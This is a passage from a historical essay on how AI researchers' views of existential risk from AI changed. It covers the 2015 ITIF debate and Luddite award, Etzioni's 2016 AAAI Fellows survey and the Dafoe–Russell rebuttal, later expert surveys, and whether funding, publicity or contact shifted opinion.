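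Ng stood by the comparison, telling a technology conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

### A debate and a Luddite award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technology, opposed warnings about AI risk because it thought they would hurt AI research. It held a public debate on 30 June 2015. The invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), mentioned that year's "digital supervillains", including the new Terminator, and asked whether the sky was really falling.

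The panel was friendlier to FLI and MIRI than the invitation suggests. One speaker, Nate Soares, was MIRI's executive director. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, noted that Russell sat on FLI's board and that both he and the roboticist Manuela Veloso had FLI grants. The other two speakers were Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president.

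Atkinson argued against the warnings, saying that AI would cure diseases and relieve poverty, that governments should double or triple spending on it, and that apocalyptic talk would discourage this. According to InsideSources, he then scolded the other panellists for having suggested to politicians and reporters that "we could all die". Soares replied that even a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be "a huge frickin' deal". FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* also quotes him as saying that nobody was asking researchers to stop. He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them serve people's goals.

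Veloso doubted that anyone would soon combine language, planning and other abilities in one machine, and said that even a hair dryer carries some danger. She still wanted more money for building protections into AI. Arkin said that AI researchers were "an arrogant crew" and needed outsiders to help them think about the consequences. According to ITIF's own account, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the panellists' guesses about when superhuman AI might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they generally agreed that research was needed to make machines work as designed. Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should be happening already.

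Less than six months later, ITIF put "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" on its list of ten candidates for the annual Luddite Award, along with campaigners for a ban on killer robots. FLI had published open letters on both subjects that year. Russell and Tegmark replied on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They wrote that if Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They also complained that ITIF called long-term safety research unnecessary without giving an argument, and that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide risks to avoid losing funding. They answered the worry about funding well, by pointing out that investment in AI had grown over the previous two years even as the debate about AI risk intensified.

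Despite the reply, the award went ahead. ITIF (2016) announced in January that the alarmists had won the public vote with 27 per cent, but did not say how many people voted. Atkinson now said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and praised Musk for funding safety research. But he objected to Musk's language, especially the phrase "summoning the demon", which he said "takes us two steps back".

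The debate did not obviously backfire, because Atkinson had already made the same accusation on stage in June. But it didn't achieve much either. Atkinson and Soares agreed that safety research should go on and still disagreed about whether anyone should tell the public why.

### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the argument with data. In March 2016 AAAI, the AI researchers' professional society, sent an anonymous survey for him to 193 of its Fellows, people honoured for long and important work in the field. The survey, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked only when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them, or 41 per cent, answered.

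| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that definition 92.5 per cent of the answers supported his view.

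Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and a research associate at FHI, replied with Russell in the same magazine. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the survey had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. A Fellow could expect superintelligence in 40 years and still be terrified of it. Russell had himself taken the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni was treating Russell's answer as evidence against Russell's own view.

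Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni's results agreed with the surveys Bostrom had cited. A researcher who put even odds on human-level AI by 2050, then 34 years away, would naturally expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years, however dangerous he thought it was. Bostrom had asked the most cited researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell said Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

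Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline. The survey they favoured, by Bostrom and a co-author, was not especially strong evidence, since only about 31 per cent of the people approached had answered, and researchers interested in the subject may be more likely to reply. Etzioni's survey is still useful evidence against the idea that superintelligence was imminent, which many newspaper readers had probably picked up. It also recorded a quarter of the Fellows who answered as believing that superintelligence would never happen, and Dafoe and Russell said little about them.

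Etzioni responded on 2 November, saying his article should not have quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He had apologized to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. Etzioni also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. But he defended the survey as unique data and did not address the complaint that it included no question about danger. Future of Humanity Institute staff called his response constructive. The magazine seems to have softened the headline later, since AI Impacts lists the article as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", but the survey doesn't support that version either.

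### Did the publicity cause the resistance?

Some sceptics said that publicity had hardened them. Brooks opened his essay by complaining of a "spate" of press articles and of famous people who worked in technology but not in AI. Atkinson blamed Musk's remark about "summoning the demon". Etzioni's article was partly a protest against news coverage. These statements show why the three men spoke up when they did. Without Hawking and Musk, there might have been no Luddite award for AI alarmists.

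These cases don't show that the publicity changed anyone's opinion of the danger. Ng and Etzioni had both sat on AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009, five years before the famous warnings. Even if neither shared all of its conclusions, they belonged to a profession that already doubted the danger. Davis and Searle were reviewing Bostrom's book and objected to what it said. Luke Muehlhauser gave Davis feedback on his review, and Davis thanked him for it. That kind of quiet contact might have prevented a quarrel, but Davis still argued firmly, if civilly, against Bostrom.

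Publicity probably did more damage by changing what people argued about than by hardening sceptics. MIRI complained that most readers would take away only "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!" and would never look at Hawking's reasons. Brooks spent much of his essay on malevolent machines, which Bostrom had not predicted. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* tried to correct this by explaining that the worry was about an AI that wipes people out as a side effect, not one that wakes up and wants to kill them. Soares said at the ITIF debate that he could hardly appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator". The bioethics site BioEdge joked about Skynet, the murderous computer in those films, even in its report on Etzioni's sceptical survey.

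The organizations were partly responsible for this. Hawking's best-known article on the subject had three co-authors, including Russell and FLI's Max Tegmark, who presumably knew that editors and readers would notice Hawking's name first. Musk cited Bostrom's book in his warnings and then paid for FLI's grants, which was almost certain to bring FLI some of his publicity.

Reporters also liked to present the debate as a fight, so a quotable sceptic could get as much attention as an alarmist. Motherboard presented Brooks as the opponent of Musk and Hawking and compared his post to a wrestling move. Splinter contrasted Ng with the same two men, and the reporter, rather than Ng, said that they were not intimately familiar with current technology.

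The best sign that opinion hardened comes from Russell. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he expressed surprise that AI researchers were claiming superhuman AI was impossible, when their field had always aimed at intelligent machines. His example was a report by the Stanford project that Eric Horvitz had started in 2014. The sentence he quoted begins "Unlike in the movies", so it was evidently written with Hollywood in mind. But Russell had no earlier survey for comparison, so the quarter of Fellows who answered "never" in 2016 may have thought so for decades.

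Comparing these sceptics with those who went to Puerto Rico would not show whether publicity hardened them, because people who accept an invitation to a closed conference are probably more open to persuasion than people who write essays telling readers not to worry. Veloso is a more useful case because she both took FLI's money and debated in public. She had served on the sceptical panel, and in June 2015 she was still doubtful about advanced AI but wanted research on safeguards. The grant had made it easy for her to cooperate without changing her forecast, and the public debate had not driven her away.

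### Where the sceptics stand now

Ng is more hostile than he was in 2015. In October 2023 he wrote in his newsletter that he had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it could happen (The Batch, *Feel the Fear*, 2023). They mentioned a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and an AI wiping people out by accident. He still wrote that such claims were sensationalist and would cause serious harm. He told a US Senate forum much the same that year. In September 2026 he was still calling the warnings science fiction, and said they were a wave of public relations intended to shape regulation (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026).

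Ng's reasons have changed more than his conclusion. In 2015 he thought the danger was too distant to work on, but now he also questions the motives of the people who warn about it, partly because many of them now work for companies that sell AI. Earlier that September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had written that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this for a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Ng's suspicion is reasonable in such a case, but it doesn't explain why MIRI and FHI said similar things when they had nothing to sell.

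In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch in October 2024, Ng describes people who began with mild remarks about the dangers of AI, received attention and praise, and became more alarmist. Publicity may well harden people this way. If it does, it should also harden sceptics, and Ng's line about Mars won him a good deal of attention.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has remained sceptical. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that he considers the probability of an AI catastrophe effectively zero, and contrasts him with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent.

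Brooks's view had changed little by September 2018, when he said in EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that truly intelligent robots would take much longer than people expected, giving everyone time to adapt. Etzioni ended his 2016 reply by saying that he and his critics still differed on many details and that "time will tell". Both statements predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what either man thinks about today's AI.

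## How much of the change in opinion can engagement explain?

Bill Hibbard and Holden Karnofsky changed their minds while Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks did not, but a few well-known cases can't show how opinion changed in a field of tens of thousands. Surveys give a rough idea, and they suggest that AI researchers' estimates of the danger changed surprisingly little, at least between 2016 and 2023. But researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, and more of them thought people should work on making it safe.

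### What researchers told the surveys

Some AI researchers were worried long before the Singularity Institute existed. In 1973 Donald Michie, who helped found AI research in Britain, described a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

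In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) mentioned Michie's poll when they reported their own, from 2012 and 2013. They had written to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences at Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They asked everyone to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

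On average, respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 18 per cent. The AGI group gave it 24 per cent and the philosophy group 18, but the most cited authors gave it 8 and the Greek researchers 6. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so people who had just attended conferences that FHI organized or hosted had a large influence on the overall figure. The two technical groups, the most cited authors and the Greek researchers, supplied only 55 responses between them.

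Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the next big survey in 2016, contacting researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction and 20 per cent to an "extremely good" one, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, expanding it from two venues to six in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

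| Survey | Invited | Answered | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | 549 | 170 (31%) | 18% (mean) |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors only | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 5% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% (median) |

The figures in the table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a fall from 18 per cent to 5. The first two are means and the others are medians, and a few very worried people can raise a mean a lot. On one of the 2023 questions about extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2. The surveys also polled different kinds of people and described different machines. The machine in Müller and Bostrom's survey could do most jobs as well as a typical person, while the one in Grace's could do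 every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Small changes in a question's wording also affect people's estimates. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They asked others how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5 per cent to the first question and 10 per cent to the second, even though losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a change of wording had a much larger effect in the institute's 2023 survey on existential risk, altering people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

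Even sympathetic readers get these numbers wrong. The typical expert in 2016 thought a catastrophe had a 5 per cent chance, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* described the result as 5 per cent of experts predicting a catastrophe.

The 2016 and 2023 results are the safest to compare because Grace used almost identical questions. The median did not change. A median of round numbers is fairly insensitive, so opinion could have shifted somewhat without moving it, but there is no sign of a large shift.

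### Can anyone trust the 5 per cent?

Sceptics have objected that worried people are more likely to fill in such a survey. Tom Dietterich, who sat on the sceptical AAAI panel and later took an FLI grant, declined to take part in 2023. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the questions encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how it would happen.

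AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the first objection well. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the result cannot come only from people committed to AI safety. The *FAQ* answers van Erven less well, because a representative group can still be guessing, and AI Impacts concedes that the estimates are not highly reliable.

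A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and got a more reassuring result. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reported on the survey and concluded that they mostly were not concerned. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4 per cent and complains that it is unclear how the team chose whom to ask. The two results may not conflict much anyway, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation.

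Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey, which asked about policy, wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This result doesn't show whether their estimates of the danger had risen, since someone who has always put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent may ask for a pause only when the disaster seems near.

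One answer did change a great deal. The share of researchers who thought society should give more priority to research on minimizing the risks of AI rose from 48 per cent in 2016 to about 70 per cent in 2022, and stayed there in 2023. Such research had grown in the meantime, so a researcher whose opinion had stayed the same would have been less likely to ask for more. The rise can't be due to ChatGPT, which came out after the 2022 survey was finished.

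This is probably the best candidate for an effect of engagement on the whole field, since FLI's letter and grants had promoted such research. But by 2022 researchers had also seen AI improve a lot and heard about biased software and faked videos, which are also risks of AI. The survey can't separate these causes.

### Progress, and what it cannot explain

If visible progress changed people's minds, their forecasts should have moved soon after the big advances, even among people who had never read Eliezer Yudkowsky, and they did. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release, that date was 2047. No debate or book ever brought forward so many researchers' forecasts in a single year.

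Individual researchers also describe reacting to progress in AI. Bart Selman's explanation in Puerto Rico was about machine perception. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the New York Times in 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to help develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. One of them, Stephanie Chan, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", even though she updated her predictions each time. Conitzer (2026) recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI systems designing better AI systems had always been an abstract, futuristic idea "until recently".

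However, the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent while the forecasts moved by 13 years. Progress evidently persuaded researchers that powerful AI was coming sooner without persuading most of them that it would be more dangerous. Matthew Barnett looked at GPT-4 and concluded that part of the problem had become easier. Someone who expects powerful AI soon needs some further reason to think it could kill us, and the arguments of the Singularity Institute and FHI were the most developed ones available. So progress and argument are not entirely competing explanations. My guess is that people found an argument they had dismissed in 2010 more interesting in 2023, though no survey tests this.

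### The book, the famous names and the money

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014. If it caused most of the change in opinion, the shift should have come after that date and mainly among its readers, and researchers should know its main ideas. Opinion did shift in this way among some very influential readers, including Musk and, by his own account, Karnofsky. But researchers generally do not know the book's main ideas. More than ten years after it became a bestseller, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is Bostrom's term for a claim on which the book depends, that nearly any goal gives a machine reason to seek resources.

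The same survey found that the experts least familiar with such concepts were the least concerned. Worried people read more about what worries them, so this doesn't show that explaining the concepts would worry those who don't know them. In AI Impacts' much larger sample, researchers who had barely thought about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else. At most, the survey shows that a great many experts had not heard the argument properly, so they can hardly have been accepting or rejecting it.

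Famous endorsers should have had the most effect on reporters, donors and the public, and the least on AI specialists, who knew that Stephen Hawking did not work in their field. The record fits this fairly well. Newspapers covered Hawking and Musk heavily, and several AI researchers wrote essays complaining about it. Endorsements from inside the field probably influence specialists more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites earlier evidence that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical writing. This preference plausibly explains why "Concrete Problems" did well. It also suggests that an institute whose main author had published his best-known work as blog posts would have had more trouble persuading these researchers.

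Funding should increase the number of people working on safety quickly, and in whatever areas the funders like, whether or not anyone's beliefs change. FLI received many applications within weeks of its call for proposals, much faster than people normally change their worldview. I think money explains the growth of research better than the book and the celebrities do, but it explains people's fears much less well.

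But somebody had to persuade Musk, Karnofsky and the other funders, so engagement may have had its largest effect through very few people. An organization that convinces one donor can get a field started even if many researchers remain unconvinced.

### Did a new generation replace the sceptics?

The cases here partly fit Max Planck's view that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Most of the public sceptics who were over 40 in 2012 kept their opinions, and many of the people who later worked on AI safety, such as Jacob Steinhardt, were students or recent graduates at the time.

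But the median for the whole field didn't rise between 2016 and 2023, when the field was growing very fast. It should have risen if younger researchers had been arriving with much greater fears. Age also predicts worry poorly in Müller and Bostrom's results. The most cited authors were older than the average academic, but they were slightly more worried than the Greek researchers. And Hinton was 75 when he changed his forecast. Turnover explains who chose to work on safety much better than it explains what the rest of the field believed.

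### Who changed because of contact?

If engagement changed opinions, people who had contact with the organizations should have changed their views more than similar people who had none, reasonably soon afterwards, and for reasons that came up in the conversation. The organizations' admirers tend to skip this test. Kaj Sotala meets it, though he was moving away from the institute's position. Hibbard meets it only partly. None of the surveys asked researchers whether they had attended a workshop, received a grant or argued with anyone from MIRI, so nobody can apply the test to the field as a whole.

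A much later experiment illustrates the difficulty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50 per cent, whereas the median AI researcher had put it at 5 per cent in 2023. The questions differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but a tenfold gap mostly reflects who attends such events. Organizers can't find out whether they can persuade sceptics unless some attend, and FLI did better than most at attracting them to its Puerto Rico conference.

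### The closed network

Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for individuals who were persuaded. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" that overlapping groups built out of effective altruism and the study of existential risk. They say that career advice, web forums, forecasting, prize competitions and research all reinforce one another, and that members then spread into companies, universities and government. In their view, the field grew because a group with shared moral convictions and a large supply of capital learned how to recruit new members, which it could do without winning arguments with outsiders.

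Much of the record supports this, from Jaan Tallinn's donations to the FLI grants that went to people already in effective altruism. Even the evidence about researchers' fears comes largely from insiders, since Bostrom ran the first survey from FHI and Grace had worked at MIRI. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anybody because money for its surveys has been easy to find. This is a slightly odd defence, because the critics are describing how easily money comes from people who share one's concerns. A better defence is its careful method, which included paying respondents to reduce bias.

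The description fits the people at the edges of the network less well. Selman, Hinton and Stuart Russell had long careers and didn't need the network's money. Open Philanthropy also chose tougher reviewers for MIRI's research than a network that only wanted agreement would have chosen. Having wealthy backers is not an argument against a belief, and AI companies have far wealthier backers.

I think the critics are mostly right about how the institutions grew, but wrong if they conclude that argument played no part. Arguments helped recruit the network's first members, including its donors. But the network's size is not evidence that outsiders agree. The same problem applies to the 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, which include those of John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which has roots in the same circles. The signatures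 are still an impressive sign of what people close to the technology expect.

### The organizations' side moved too

The argument's defenders were changing it while critics were still assessing it, and specialists seem to have become more worried during years when the average AI researcher did not. At an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, the median participant put the chance of superintelligent AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent. In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely AI was to ruin most of humanity's future, and reported the 44 replies in *existential risk from ai survey results*. The median estimate was 20 per cent for ruin caused by too little technical safety research, and 30 per cent for ruin caused by AI systems not doing what their makers intended. The questions differ, since a ruined future need not mean extinction,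 and one commenter suspected that answers depended partly on knowing who had asked.

People worried about AI also stopped agreeing about what the danger was. Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", that AI would probably transform the economy over several years before anything like a hard takeoff. He measured this by how quickly world output doubled, much as Robin Hanson had in 2008. The 2021 survey that Astral Codex Ten discussed asked specialists about several possible disasters: a single superintelligence of the kind Bostrom described, many AI systems gradually taking influence from people, an economy that pursues the wrong measures of success, a war, or deliberate misuse. No scenario came close to a majority. In 2008, critics of the institute could usually assume they were arguing against the single superintelligence scenario.

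Hanson had some reason to feel vindicated. The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed had also been on his side, giving only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within two years. It is harder to say that critics caused the shift, because deep learning improved fairly steadily with larger models and more data, and this alone would make gradual progress look more likely.

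The shift in opinion has since partly reversed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated research could speed AI up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, which is quite close to what Yudkowsky was saying in 2008. But its signatories describe several companies and countries that are afraid to slow down alone, rather than a single AI built in a basement. Hanson's side of the debate still looks better on the question he cared about most, whether one small project would leave the rest of the world behind.

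### What is missing from the record

Much of the early evidence has survived by luck. Organizers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College used electronic voting devices to poll prominent AI researchers but never published the results. Müller and Bostrom obtained them years later and found that 50 of 123 people had said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Michie's poll survives only as a few lines and a graph. An informal survey from August 2007, by Bruce Klein of the Singularity Institute, is available only in a web archive. Other pages were deliberately taken down, including Roko's post for several years and many of Alexander Kruel's.

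The AAAI panel and the Puerto Rico conference might have revealed the most about expert opinion, but both meetings were closed. People's later memories supply some of the missing information, although Yudkowsky's account of Puerto Rico as a disaster depends heavily on what happened eleven months later.

The surviving archive also overrepresents critics who came to argue in the organizations' own venues, because MIRI paid for transcripts and LessWrong kept its comment threads. A researcher who read one article and dismissed it as nonsense left no record. Such people were probably the majority of critics, and if some of them later changed their minds, we don't know why.

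Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had ignored their questionnaire and pressed them to answer, and three did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had been attacking the ambitions of AI researchers for decades, declined. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and let them print his reply.
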